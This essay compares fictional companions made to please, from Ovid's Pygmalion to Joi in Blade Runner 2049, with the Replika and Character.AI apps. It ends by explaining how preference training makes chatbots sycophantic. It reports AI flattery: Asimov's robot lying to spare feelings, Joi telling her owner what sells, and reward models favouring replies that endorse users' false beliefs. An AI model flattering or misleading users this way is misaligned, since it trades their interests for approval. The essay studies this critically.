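# Fictional companions built to please, compared with the AI companion apps that followed

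## Which fictional companions and which apps are compared?

An AI companion is a program or robot, real or fictional, whose purpose is to be someone's friend, partner or confidant rather than to do tasks. Storytellers have imagined such companions for about two centuries, or for two millennia if a statue that comes to life counts. Since 2017 companies have offered commercial companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, in which a user talks, usually by typing, with an artificial friend or lover who answers at any hour. People often cite fiction when they argue about AI, as the literary scholar Beguš observes in *Artificial Humanities* (2025), and a film's artificial girlfriend is easily used as a warning about the one on a phone. Whether the films and books anticipated the apps depends first on which works and products are compared.

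### The stories

Most of the many artificial beings in fiction have little to do with Replika. The ones that are comparable are "made to please", meaning that somebody builds or sells them and they exist to satisfy their owner.

The conditions rule out some famous cases. In *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein does not build his creature to please anyone. Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), charms the young man who comes to examine her, but her maker wanted to see whether she could, and she uses the charm to escape. Herbie, the mind-reading robot in Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), is a borderline case. He flatters people by telling them what they long to hear, but his mind-reading comes from a manufacturing accident and nobody owns him as a friend.

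A fictional companion qualifies if someone made it to keep its owner happy, even if it bores him, frightens him or leaves him.

The oldest clear case is Pygmalion, a sculptor on Cyprus in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from around 8 CE. Disgusted with the women around him, he lives alone, carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with the carving. He kisses it and imagines that it kisses him back. He brings it gifts, dresses it and lays it on a couch with a pillow under its head. At the festival of Venus he is too embarrassed to ask for the ivory girl herself, so he prays for a wife like her. Venus understands what he means, and when he goes home and touches the statue, the ivory softens into a living woman. She blushes, opens her eyes and sees the daylight and her lover at the same moment. They marry and have a child. Ovid doesn't name her (later writers called her "Galatea"),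 and she never speaks.

Beguš treats this myth as one of the main patterns in how people imagine AI. In some modern versions, she notes, the woman becomes fully human. In others she remains an object that looks human, and her owner keeps treating her as a person. The apps belong with the second kind, although their companions can talk.

Ovid's sculptor is maker and owner in one. Most later stories divide the roles, as the following list of works shows.

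| Story | Date | Who makes the companion | Whom it must please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovid, "Pygmalion" (*Metamorphoses*, Book 10) | c. 8 CE | Pygmalion, a sculptor | Pygmalion himself |
| E. T. A. Hoffmann, "The Sandman" | 1816 | Professor Spalanzani, with the lens-seller Coppola | Polite society, and the student Nathanael |
| Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, *Tomorrow's Eve* | 1886 | A fictional Thomas Edison | Lord Ewald, unhappy with the woman he loves |
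| Lester del Rey, "Helen O'Loy" | 1938 | Two friends, who alter a household robot | Dave, one of the two |
| Isaac Asimov, "Satisfaction Guaranteed" | 1951 | U.S. Robots, a manufacturer | Claire Belmont, a housewife, in a home trial |
| Ira Levin, *The Stepford Wives* | 1972 | The Men's Association of a suburb | Its members, the husbands |
| Steven Spielberg, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (film) | 2001 | Cybertronics, a manufacturer | Monica Swinton, whose son lies in suspended animation |
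| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | 2010 | Blue Gamma, a software company | Customers who want a digital pet |
| *Black Mirror*, "Be Right Back" (television) | 2013 | A service that imitates the dead from their online traces | Martha, whose partner has died |
| Spike Jonze, *Her* (film) | 2013 | A software company | Theodore Twombly, a man in the middle of a divorce |
| Denis Villeneuve, *Blade Runner 2049* (film) | 2017 | The Wallace Corporation | K, a police officer, and any other buyer |
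| Kazuo Ishiguro, *Klara and the Sun* | 2021 | A manufacturer of "Artificial Friends" | Josie, a sick teenager |

Some rows fit less well than others. Hoffmann leaves it unclear what Spalanzani wants from his clockwork girl, Olimpia, beyond a sensation at his party. Samantha, the voice in *Her*, begins as an operating system that sorts email, and the love affair comes later. *Blade Runner 2049* came out some months after Replika launched, and Ishiguro's novel came out four years after, so neither could be a prediction of that app, though both are older than Character.AI.

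### What a companion app consists of

From 1951 onward, every maker in the table is a company except Levin's club of husbands. The real makers are also companies, though academics built chatbots before they did. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords from what a person typed and turned them into questions, much as a therapist might. He named it after the heroine of Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*. Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a friend to chat with. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had 660 million users.

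De Freitas and colleagues also offer a workable test for telling an AI companion from an AI assistant. An assistant answers neutrally and helps until a task is done, while a companion answers with sympathy, has no task, and its designers want the relationship to continue. Many people confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, so some use the same app in both ways, but this report doesn't count ChatGPT as a companion app because its maker sells it mainly as a tool.

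A language model writes a modern companion's replies. This program takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is finished. Engineers train the model on an enormous body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers after each prediction so that the fragment that actually came next would score higher. Developers then usually add preference training, which adjusts the model towards replies that people rate higher or choose over others. This makes models more pleasant to talk to, but it also contributes to their flattery.

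A language model on its own has no particular character, and it keeps nothing from one message to the next unless someone feeds the earlier messages back in. The companion the user knows comes from three things the app adds.

The persona is a text that gives the companion a name, a temperament, a history with the user, and perhaps some sample lines. The app puts this text before the conversation, and the model continues in keeping with it. For the companion's memory, the app saves facts about the user and adds the relevant ones alongside the persona. The avatar is a face and body on the screen, often with a voice, and does not affect what the companion says.

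Suppose a user tells Sam, her companion in an app, that the interview is over. The app puts her message at the end of a longer text, which might include a description of Sam (warm, teases a little, a friend for the past year), a saved note that the interview was for a nursing job and that her sister expected her to fail, and the last few dozen messages. The model continues this text with something Sam would plausibly write, so Sam asks how the nursing interview went and whether the sister has heard. To the user, it looks as though a friend had been wondering about it all day, but the program did no processing related to the interview between her previous message and this one.

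Apps vary in how they do this. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) describes companions as a mixture of language models and scripted dialogue. Vidler and Middleweek collected 14,081 comments about faults in Replika that users had posted on Reddit between the app's launch in 2017 and the end of 2020, before it moved to a large language model. The word "scripted" appears 1,378 times and "forgot" 417 times. These counts don't show how many of the comments were complaints, but they suggest that users noticed when Replika used a scripted line or forgot something.

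The layers are also stored on the company's computers, where the user can't access them. The company can change any of them overnight, as Replika's users found in February 2023 when the company removed the companion's capacity for erotic roleplay.

### Replika and Character.AI

The reporter Rödder (2026), in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, put the number of active companion apps at more than 300. Replika and Character.AI make a good comparison because they have opposite designs. Replika gives each user one companion and invites the user to grow attached to it. Character.AI offers a library of characters, most of them made by other users.

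Replika grew out of the death of founder Eugenia Kuyda's best friend in a car accident in 2015. According to Rödder, Kuyda, a former journalist, began coding a chatbot to take his place. Her company, Luka, launched Replika in 2017. On Replika's *Press & Research* page, the company calls it the first AI companionship app, but that claim depends on how one classes XiaoIce, which is three years older. Kuyda told Rödder that one can think of Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one". She handed the running of the company to Dmytro Klochko in 2025 and remains an adviser.

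Basic conversation with Replika is free. In 2024, according to De Freitas and colleagues, a subscription cost $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, and let the user choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The spouse setting included an invitation to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a consumer review, also found that romance was a paid upgrade. Luka rebuilt the app in 2026 with three-dimensional avatars, live video calls and a new memory system.

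Sources disagree on how many people use Replika as a romantic partner. De Freitas and colleagues write that roughly half of users are in a romantic relationship with their Replika, while Kuyda told Rödder that only a small number are. The higher figure comes from a 2022 case study, before the removal of erotic roleplay, so the share may have fallen since. Kuyda gave no number and had good reason to play the matter down. Klochko doesn't mention romance in describing the product's purpose, writing that the company wants to help the user "flourish in real life".

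The size of Replika's user base is just as hard to establish. Replika claimed more than 42 million users in 2026, but in February of that year Rödder reported a company figure of over 30 million. Neither figure comes with a definition of a user. De Freitas and colleagues had put *active* users at 2.5 million in 2024, so the tens of millions probably include everyone who ever opened an account. Kuyda says that most users are over 30 and many over 40, but at the time of the interview people signing up only had to state their age, so her claim depends on their honesty.

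Character.AI is newer, and its users are younger. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas (a different person from the researcher Julian De Freitas), both formerly of Google, founded it in November 2021. According to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), the app let people talk freely with many "Characters", mostly created by other users. Someone describes a character, such as a film hero, a historical figure, a boyfriend or a bully, and anyone else can then talk to it.

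Even a bully can be a companion made to please. A user who picks a cruel character for an evening of melodrama gets what they came for, as the audience of a good villain does, and the company runs the service so that they will come back. The apps involve more parties than the stories do. One person writes the character, a company's model generates its dialogue, and another person falls for it.

The best recent figures for use come from a sworn declaration that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, made to a bankruptcy court on 13 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that Adams said the app has about 12 million active users a month, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Adams was under oath, but he was also looking for a buyer and had good reason to make the audience sound devoted. He added that use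 varies widely, so a core of very heavy users could be pulling the average up. It is unclear whether the figures date from before or after the company began shutting users under 18 out of open-ended chats in October 2025.

Other counts are higher. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who is suing the company, alleged in January that it had over 20 million monthly users, and De Freitas and colleagues reported 28 million active users in 2024. The three figures come from different parties, which may have counted different things, so the apparent decline may not be real, although the ban on minors would help to explain one. A footnote in one of the company's court filings gives a figure of about 163 million, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. That figure covers all current and past users, so it measures how many people have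 ever tried the app, not how many stayed.

The company earns money from subscriptions and, since mid-2025, from advertising. By August 2026 the two brought in nearly equal amounts. It filed for bankruptcy that October, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. It has since announced a buyer that plans to keep the app running if the court approves the sale (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

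### Flattery, dependence and money

Pygmalion's bride never contradicts him. Constant agreement is the most obvious trait to look for in both the fictional companions and the apps. In real systems, researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own good. By this definition, it isn't sycophantic for a friend, real or artificial, to be kind to someone who has had a bad day, but it is sycophantic to call that person's ruinous plan brilliant.

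The comparison also covers whether owners become emotionally dependent, meaning that they rely on a companion so heavily that its absence causes distress or it crowds out other relationships. De Freitas and colleagues point out that lonely people may be the most likely to download a companion app, so an unhappy user is weak evidence that the app caused harm. Novels don't have this problem because the author decides what causes a character's unhappiness.

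Profit becomes a motive when the maker and the owner are different people. Pygmalion made his companion for himself, but Luka and Character.AI need customers who return. Companies track this as engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by messages per session or by how many users come back. If a user is content after ten minutes and closes the app, that may be the best outcome for the user and a poor one for the firm. The stories should therefore be compared on how they portray the seller as well as the companion, and on whether their authors noticed that what pleases an owner can differ from what profits a maker.

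## How can a story be judged as a forecast when stories also shaped the apps?

A story can resemble a later app because its author understood something about people and machines, because the app's builders knew the story, or by luck, since writers have produced hundreds of stories about artificial lovers. Only the first explanation earns the author credit for a forecast, and resemblance alone isn't enough to tell which one is right.

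### Four tests

Vague stories fit almost any future, so a story has to be judged as a forecast on four specifics: whether the real outcome appears in it, whether that outcome has the same cause as in real life, whether it happens to the same kind of people, and whether the story was written before the real case.

Suppose a novelist in 1990 wrote about a widower who stops visiting his daughter because his robot companion is easier company. Thirty years later, some users of a companion app drop their friends. The novelist got the outcome right. But if the robot has a faulty circuit that makes it jealous, while the app keeps its users with frequent affectionate notifications, the novelist got the cause wrong, and readers who took the book as a warning would have checked for faulty circuits. If the app's users are mostly teenagers, those readers would also have tried to protect the wrong age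 group.

A story can be a forecast only if it came before the first real case of what it describes, and that case can be much earlier than the first app. In the 1960s, people were already responding to the chatbot ELIZA as if it were human, a reaction now known as the ELIZA effect. A story from 1990 about confiding in a machine could therefore describe something its author had read in a newspaper.

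Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1938) does well on some of the tests and badly on others. Dave, a mechanic, and Phil, a medical student, modify a household robot meant to cook and clean. The robot, Helen, develops emotions and falls in love with Dave. He avoids her for a while, then marries her, and they live together on his farm. Over the years Phil alters her face so that she seems to age along with her husband. When Dave dies, she writes to Phil that she is going to drink acid, and asks him to bury her with Dave and keep their secret. Phil, the narrator, admits in the last line that he loved her too.

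Del Rey's story passes the date test because he wrote it more than a quarter of a century before ELIZA and 79 years before Replika. It also passes on the outcome, if the outcome is a man taking a machine as his wife, since Replika's subscribers have been able to pick "spouse" from a menu. The likeness is loose, though, because Helen falls in love first and Dave resists, whereas in the apps nobody can vouch for any feelings but the user's.

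Del Rey anticipated little about why companion apps behave as they do. In his story, two friends want a better housekeeper and accidentally create a woman with feelings. Nobody trained Helen towards the replies Dave liked best, and no company profits when he comes home to her. Del Rey also doesn't look for any harm to the owner. Dave gets a long marriage, and the harm falls on Helen, who destroys herself, and Phil, who spends his life in love with his friend's wife.

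Dave is also not much like the people who use the apps. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast interview from early 2023, Kuyda said users included widowers, people with disabilities, carers, gay people who could not come out where they lived, and husbands and wives who felt they had to be strong all the time. She said the largest group then was young adults between 18 and 25, though she has since described most users as over 30. Dave has a trade and a devoted best friend, and he isn't looking for company when he opens up the robot.

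### Matches by luck

A story can easily get the outcome right, and *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) gives a rough measure of how easily. In June 2019 Beguš asked 250 American crowdworkers to continue a story in which a human creates an artificial human and then either the creator or somebody else falls in love with it. In March 2023 she gave the same openings to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 80 more stories. The openings already included the love affair, so its presence in the results is uninformative. But they did not mention science or machines, and every story still centered on a scientific or technological invention.

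An amateur given a one-line premise produces a technological lover almost automatically, but seldom a lonely owner. Loneliness appeared in only 25 of the 250 human texts, and grief in 11. These rates are only a guide, because Replika was already two years old when the crowdworkers wrote, and at least one of them had *Ex Machina* in mind.

At such rates, a large genre will probably contain a few stories that are right by luck. Suppose a story has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right kind of owner and a one-in-ten chance (this figure is a guess) of picking the right cause. If the two are independent, one story in a hundred gets both right by luck. Among 300 stories about artificial lovers, about three should do so, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Readers who know how things turned out will remember those stories as prophetic and forget the rest.

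Stories also survive for reasons unrelated to accuracy. "Helen O'Loy" is still in print largely because other writers admired it. In 1970 the Science Fiction Writers of America chose it as one of the best stories from before the Nebula Awards existed, and editors have reprinted it since, most recently in 2021. A comparison between famous stories and the apps therefore uses the stories that editors and audiences liked enough to keep.

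To sample the stories fairly, a researcher would have to set her criteria before seeing any results. She would first use the record of the apps to list the outcomes to look for. Then she would choose a rule for including stories that does not depend on how well they predicted the apps, such as everything published in English between 1930 and 2016 in which somebody makes or sells an artificial companion. She could find print stories through the Internet Speculative Fiction Database, which lists the contents of magazines and anthologies, but would need a separate list for film and television. From these she might draw a hundred titles at random, including ones nobody has read in decades. Two readers who did not know the study's purpose would note what happens to the owner in each story, why it happens and what sort of person the owner is. Only then would anyone compare the notes with the apps,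 counting as misses the stories in which a robot strangles its owner or turns into a real woman.

The well-known companions, from Pygmalion's bride to Ishiguro's Klara, are far from a representative sample of such characters. A close match between one of them and the apps can suggest that its author saw something coming, but it can't show that fictional forecasts are generally accurate.

### Describing the present

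Some science fiction writers would object to judging stories as forecasts at all. The best-known statement of this view is in the introduction that Ursula K. Le Guin added in 1976 to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her novel about a planet whose people have no fixed sex. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote, and she argued that prediction is the business of prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. A novelist sets up a thought experiment, as Mary Shelley did when she let a young doctor create a human being in his laboratory, and uses it to say something about people as they already are. In her own novel, Le Guin was describing people as already androgynous, when looked at in a certain light, rather than forecasting that they would become so.

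"Helen O'Loy" makes more sense as a description of what some men in 1938 wanted from marriage than as a forecast. A machine built for housework becomes the perfect wife and can't go on living once her husband is dead. The description is quite exact, but the story contains little about robots, and del Rey may not have meant it to.

Le Guin allowed that an artist may now and then be a seer, and she called extrapolation (extending a present trend) a minor element of science fiction. Her position also allows description to work as forecast. If an author accurately describes a lasting human trait, such as the wish for a listener who never gets tired, the description will still hold when somebody builds a machine that caters to it. Such a story would describe the people well, and perhaps the outcome, but it would do badly on any cause that depends on how a company makes money or trains its software,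 unless the author had also paid attention to companies and software.

### What the makers and users had seen

An author can look prescient through luck, when the story and the app have no connection, or through influence, when the story shaped the app. If an engineer watches a film and builds what is in it, the product will closely match the film, but we can't tell from the match whether the film's writer could predict the future.

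The *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back", which aired in February 2013, is the hardest case to judge. After Martha's partner Ash dies in a car accident, she subscribes to a service that imitates him from what he wrote online. It first texts her, then phones her in his voice, and finally arrives as an android with his face. The small ways it differs from Ash wear her down, and she eventually shuts it in the attic.

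Kuyda was led to Replika by the death of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who was hit by a car while crossing a street in Moscow on 28 November 2015. She already ran Luka, a company whose first bot handled restaurant reservations. Her engineers had also trained bots, for fun, to talk like characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. While rereading Mazurenko's texts, she thought of making a bot that would talk like him. The engineers trained a neural network on more than 30 million lines of Russian, then added over 8,000 lines of his messages, collected from ten friends and relatives. The bot used his words when it could, but most of the time it replied in generic Russian.

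Kuyda opened the bot to the public in May 2016. Four friends told her that it disturbed them and they would not use it, while the dead man's mother defended it. Kuyda read the logs that users agreed to share and found that people came mostly to tell him things they had never had time to say. The bot was more useful as a listener than as an imitation, and the following year Luka launched Replika, a chatbot that listened but did not imitate a dead person.

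"Be Right Back" passes, or very nearly passes, all four tests for the Mazurenko bot. In the episode, which came out three years before the bot, a dead man is imitated through his messages because Martha is grieving and a company has the means to exploit his online traces. Martha has lost her partner, whereas Kuyda had lost a friend. The fit is much weaker for Replika itself, since most of its users are not talking to anyone who has died.

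It is unclear whether the episode gave Kuyda the idea. Sisto writes in *Chatting With the Dead* that it inspired her, and other retellings agree. In the more modest 2016 account, Kuyda watched the episode at some point after Mazurenko's death and had mixed feelings about it. She wondered whether a memorial bot helps people let go or amounts to "having a dead person in your attic". She already had the company, the engineers and thousands of messages, so she could have thought of the bot without the episode. But she and her friends knew about the episode by the time the bot was public. One friend, who thought the bot was a bad joke, complained on Facebook that she had failed to learn the episode's lesson.

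Kuyda's debt to the cinema is just as hard to pin down. Beguš writes that the film *Her* both inspired her and confirmed the direction she was taking. According to the Machines Like Us podcast episode *Can AI Companions Cure Loneliness?* (2024), she was already developing similar technology when she first saw the film. She told The Cognitive Revolution that she began experimenting in 2012, the year before both *Her* and "Be Right Back". She started because neural networks had just made a leap in recognising objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and she guessed that conversation would be next. But she also said that chatbots had always fascinated her, that something like a personal AI companion appears in nearly every science fiction film, and that it was the one thing nobody had built. Asked what Replika should look like by 2025 or 2030, she pointed to Joi, the hologram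 in *Blade Runner 2049*.

By her account, new technology determined when she started, and films gave her a picture of the finished product. But a founder's memory is weak evidence on either point, because mentioning a film is the quickest way to explain an odd product to an interviewer, and a story about progress in neural networks makes a founder sound far-sighted.

Fiction also led some users to the apps. In *Artificial intelligence, real emotion*, a report for the Associated Press, Hadero (2024) interviewed Derek Carrier, a 39-year-old from Michigan who had tried the companion app Paradot because of Joi and gave his companion her name. Carrier knew that his companion was a program but said he developed feelings anyway. He had never had a romantic partner, in part because Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, made dating difficult, and he had wanted one before he heard of Paradot. The film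 seems to have led him to the app, but it did not create that wish. Within a few months he had cut back to talking to his companion about once a week.

Depounti and Natale (2025), in *Wild dreams and small routines*, interviewed 20 women in late 2023 who used Replika at least once a day. When asked why they downloaded it, two credited science fiction. One had watched many playthroughs of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids who gain feelings. The other, whose favourite writer was Asimov, saw an advertisement for Replika while looking for videos of a robot. A third woman downloaded it out of boredom, having run out of things to watch while recovering from foot surgery, and thought she might never have used it without the operation. But she too described talking to a computer as something out of science fiction.

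The women volunteered through online Replika groups, so two out of 20 is not a reliable estimate for users in general. The interviews are better evidence of how fiction affects people once they have the app. Many of the women used films to work out what they were dealing with. One asked her Replika whether it wanted to take over the world, as machines do in bad movies. It answered that it would not before 2026, and that she would be safe because she was its wife.

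In a 2023 interview, Kuyda guessed that perhaps 40 percent of users wanted a romantic partner, well above the "small number" she gave Rödder three years later. She said the demand had surprised the company but seemed normal in hindsight, since in every film about AI somebody falls in love with the machine. The interviewer asked whether users behaved this way because they had seen the films or whether the films reflected how people are. "I think both," she said.

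### Did Pygmalion steer the developers?

In *Artificial Humanities*, Beguš makes the fullest case for fiction's influence. She argues that AI took a humanlike direction partly because our culture had imagined it that way, and that fiction added to the excitement about humanlike machines.

Beguš argues that Ovid's tale gave later writers a pattern. In the nineteenth century they replaced the sculptor with an engineer, as Villiers did with his fictional Edison. Real inventors knew the pattern and drew on it when deciding what a talking machine should be like. Weizenbaum's choice of the name ELIZA is one sign of this, and Hanson Robotics advertised its robot Sophia as "a real, live electronic girl". Designers then kept giving machines the names, faces and manners of people, and few asked what a machine might do better if it didn't imitate a human. Beguš thinks this has narrowed the technology,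 and she wants developers to treat AI as fundamentally nonhuman even when users experience it as a person.

In her 2023 paper, Beguš supports the link from stories to engineers partly by listing Kuyda and David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, among the creators who have acknowledged drawing on fiction. The paper also points to a route that does not depend on the creators' own interest in fiction. Developers train language models on writing that includes novels, and the GPT models in her experiment reproduced the Pygmalion plot as readily as the crowdworkers did. When an app prompts such a model to play a devoted girlfriend, the model continues the text in the way devoted girlfriends tend to talk in its training data. Some of that data is fiction, so a companion may sound like a film character because its model learned from scripts and novels.

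The rival explanation is that lonely people want company and would have got companion apps regardless of what anyone had written about Pygmalion. Before Replika existed, Kuyda's team tested a prototype banking assistant in small Russian towns. The bot had no face and no love story, but a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and told the team that nobody else talked to her that way. Cool Hunting (2016) quoted Kuyda saying that people also grew attached to Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped electronic pets of the 1990s, so a machine did not have to pass for human for lonely users to become attached to it.

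Who uses the apps, and when, also fits the explanation that loneliness drives demand. Hadero cites a Stanford survey of roughly 1,000 students who had used Replika for over a month, the great majority of whom were lonely. Beguš herself reports that such apps began to flourish during the Covid-19 pandemic and that their American users come mostly from thinly populated parts of the country.

Beguš's own history contains further evidence against the claim that stories led and engineers followed. Villiers began his novel about an android just after the real Edison invented the phonograph, so the invention prompted the fiction. In 1804, twelve years before Hoffmann published "The Sandman", the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen finished a speaking machine that could say in French, "you are my friend" and "I love you with all my heart".

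Beguš also describes stories told by the Tlingit, the Tsimshian and other peoples of the Pacific Northwest, in which a widower carves a wooden likeness of his dead wife. In the Tlingit version the figure begins to move but never talks. The tellers presumably did not get the idea from Ovid's Pygmalion. If they invented much the same tale independently, the wish behind it is probably older than any version and could have produced both the stories and the apps. Beguš comes close to saying so. In *Making AI More Human*, a 2026 interview in Nautilus, she called a world full of AI companions the "logical trajectory" of a human tendency to form relationships.

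The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because demand explains why companion apps exist and progress in software explains why they appeared when they did. The Pygmalion story had circulated for two thousand years without leading to such an app, and Kuyda began work soon after neural networks improved. Without *Her* or *Black Mirror*, something like Replika would probably have arrived at about the same time.

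Loneliness is a weaker explanation for the form the apps took. A lonely person can become attached to an egg-shaped electronic pet, yet companies mostly chose to sell simulated friends and lovers with human names and faces. Fiction probably influenced that choice, and also how ready people like Carrier were to try the apps. It is hard to say how much, since someone who misses human company might well want a simulated human without any influence from fiction. XiaoIce's earlier success in China doesn't settle the question, because its designers could have seen the same films.

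Influence therefore weakens the evidence from some matches between fiction and the apps much more than from others. A founder who admires a film can copy a voice, a name, round-the-clock availability or a readiness to fall in love, so a match on any of these is poor evidence of foresight. Harm is harder to explain as copying, because no company sets out to make a companion that its user can neither live with nor delete, like the one Martha keeps in her attic in "Be Right Back". If some users end up with one anyway, the episode was right about something in grief that the makers did not put into the product on purpose. Users can also act out a plot, so the most convincing matches are with outcomes that neither the company nor its customers wanted.

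## Did fiction foresee that companions would flatter, and why?

Hardly anyone asks for a companion that lies to flatter them, but many people like one when they get it. Storytellers noticed this long before the apps existed, but they disagreed about the cause. Hoffmann attributed it to the listener's vanity, Asimov to a safety rule, and *Blade Runner 2049* to the seller.

### A listener who only sighs

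In Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a student and amateur poet called Nathanael is engaged to Clara, who loves him but doesn't humour him. He believes an evil power is out to ruin his life, and she tells him it has a hold on him only while he believes in it. When he reads her a long, gloomy poem on the subject, she tells him to throw it in the fire, and he shouts that she is a lifeless automaton.

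Back at university he falls for Olimpia, whom Professor Spalanzani has presented to local society as his daughter. She sings and dances in perfect time, and her hand is ice-cold. Nathanael visits her every day, reads her everything he has ever written, and feels he has never had such a good listener. She doesn't embroider, look out of the window, feed a bird, play with a lapdog or disguise a yawn as a cough. She sits for hours with her eyes fixed on his, says "Ah! Ah!" and wishes him good night when he goes. Nathanael decides that she alone understands him. When his friend Siegmund remarks that she moves like clockwork, Nathanael blames Siegmund's cold, prosaic nature. Then he walks in on Spalanzani and the lens-seller Coppola fighting over her body, sees that her wax face has no eyes, and goes mad.

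Olimpia never agrees with anything, so she isn't sycophantic in the sense that AI researchers use. Nathanael supplies the agreement himself, and Hoffmann writes that her voice seemed to him to come from within his own being. That makes him more like the people who confided in ELIZA than a user whose chatbot has called him brilliant. Hoffmann did accurately describe a preference for companions that never object, since Nathanael finds the doll deeper than the woman who tells him when he is wrong.

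After the scandal, Hoffmann writes, the town's young men grow nervous about their sweethearts and want proof that the women aren't dolls. They ask them to sing and dance a little out of time, to embroider or play with the pug during readings, and above all to say something now and then that shows they have been thinking.

### A robot that may not hurt anyone

In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), the mind-reading robot Herbie flatters people because he must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm.

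Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too, and that the woman who once visited him was only a cousin. Calvin, who has never bothered about her looks, starts wearing make-up. Herbie also falsely tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and chosen Bogert as his successor, so Bogert stops taking Lanning's orders. Then Ashe tells Calvin that he is getting married.

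Calvin works out why Herbie lies. A robot that can't read minds understands harm as physical injury, but Herbie can sense a disappointment coming, so he counts an unwelcome truth as harm and the law compels him to lie. Calvin uses the same law to take revenge. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in the factory, and Herbie knows. Telling them would wound their pride, because a machine would have solved what they couldn't, but withholding the answer would hurt them too. Calvin repeats this dilemma until Herbie's mind breaks down.

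Each of Herbie's lies spares somebody pain for a few days and hurts them more later. His victims design robots for a living, but their expertise doesn't protect them.

### "Everything you want to hear"

Joi, in *Blade Runner 2049*, is a hologram that the Wallace Corporation sells as a live-in girlfriend. The company's advertisements offer buyers everything they want to see and hear. Her owner, K, is a manufactured man whom the police use to hunt others of his kind. When he comes home, she projects a steak dinner over his bowl of noodles and changes outfits until one suits the evening.

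K then finds evidence that he may have been born rather than made. Joi says she always knew he was special, and she gives him a human name, Joe. He turns out not to be the child he thought he was. After the corporation's enforcer crushes the device that holds his Joi, a giant Joi advertisement leans down to him on a bridge, tells him he looks lonely and calls him "a good Joe".

Viewers still argue over what this means. The shared name suggests that his Joi's endearments were stock phrases. But she also persuaded K to delete her backup at home, risking her own survival to protect him, and it is hard to see why a customer would want to hear that. Either way, Villeneuve gives a reason for the flattery that neither Hoffmann nor Asimov had considered. A company has found that people will pay to be told they are special, so Joi tells K that he is.

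### How a model learns to agree

Preference training can turn a chatbot into a flatterer through many small human choices, without a First Law or an advertising slogan.

Suppose a user writes that he refused to attend his brother's wedding because his brother chose someone else as best man, and asks whether he was right. The model produces two replies. One tells him he was right to stand up for himself. The other says it sounds painful and asks whether he might regret missing the day. A rater, either a paid worker or the user himself, picks the better reply, and the company stores the choice with thousands of others.

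Engineers then train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one reply over the other. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. The gap therefore equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who pick A. It is zero if raters split evenly, and ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, if 60 percent of them pick the agreeable reply.

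Finally, the engineers train the chatbot to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The number β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If a model starts out agreeing half the time and β is 5, the raters' mild preference for agreement makes the agreeable reply 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely as the other, so the model now agrees about 88 percent of the time.

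The table applies the same sum to other values, always for a model that starts at 50 percent.

| Raters who pick the agreeable reply | Model agrees, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| 56% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

In the top row, where raters lean slightly towards correction, training makes the model less agreeable. Training exaggerates whatever lean the raters have.

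The figures are only illustrative, but the formulas come from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training. The paper also shows that the effect is weak when a model almost never agreed to begin with. At β = 5 and a 60 percent preference, a model that starts out agreeing 1 percent of the time ends at only about 7 percent.

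A model trained on raters' preferences can learn to flatter even if the raters reject the worst flattery. Suppose a model agrees half the time, in ten equally likely ways. Raters prefer nine of these replies to a correction 60 percent of the time, but they reject the tenth, which congratulates a man on giving up his heart medicine, 99 percent of the time. The tenth reply lowers the average score for agreement to slightly below the score for correction. But at β = 5, the model drops that reply and agrees about 87 percent of the time using the other nine.

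Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions on which a user had stated a false belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. When they had a chatbot write several replies and keep the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of replies made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

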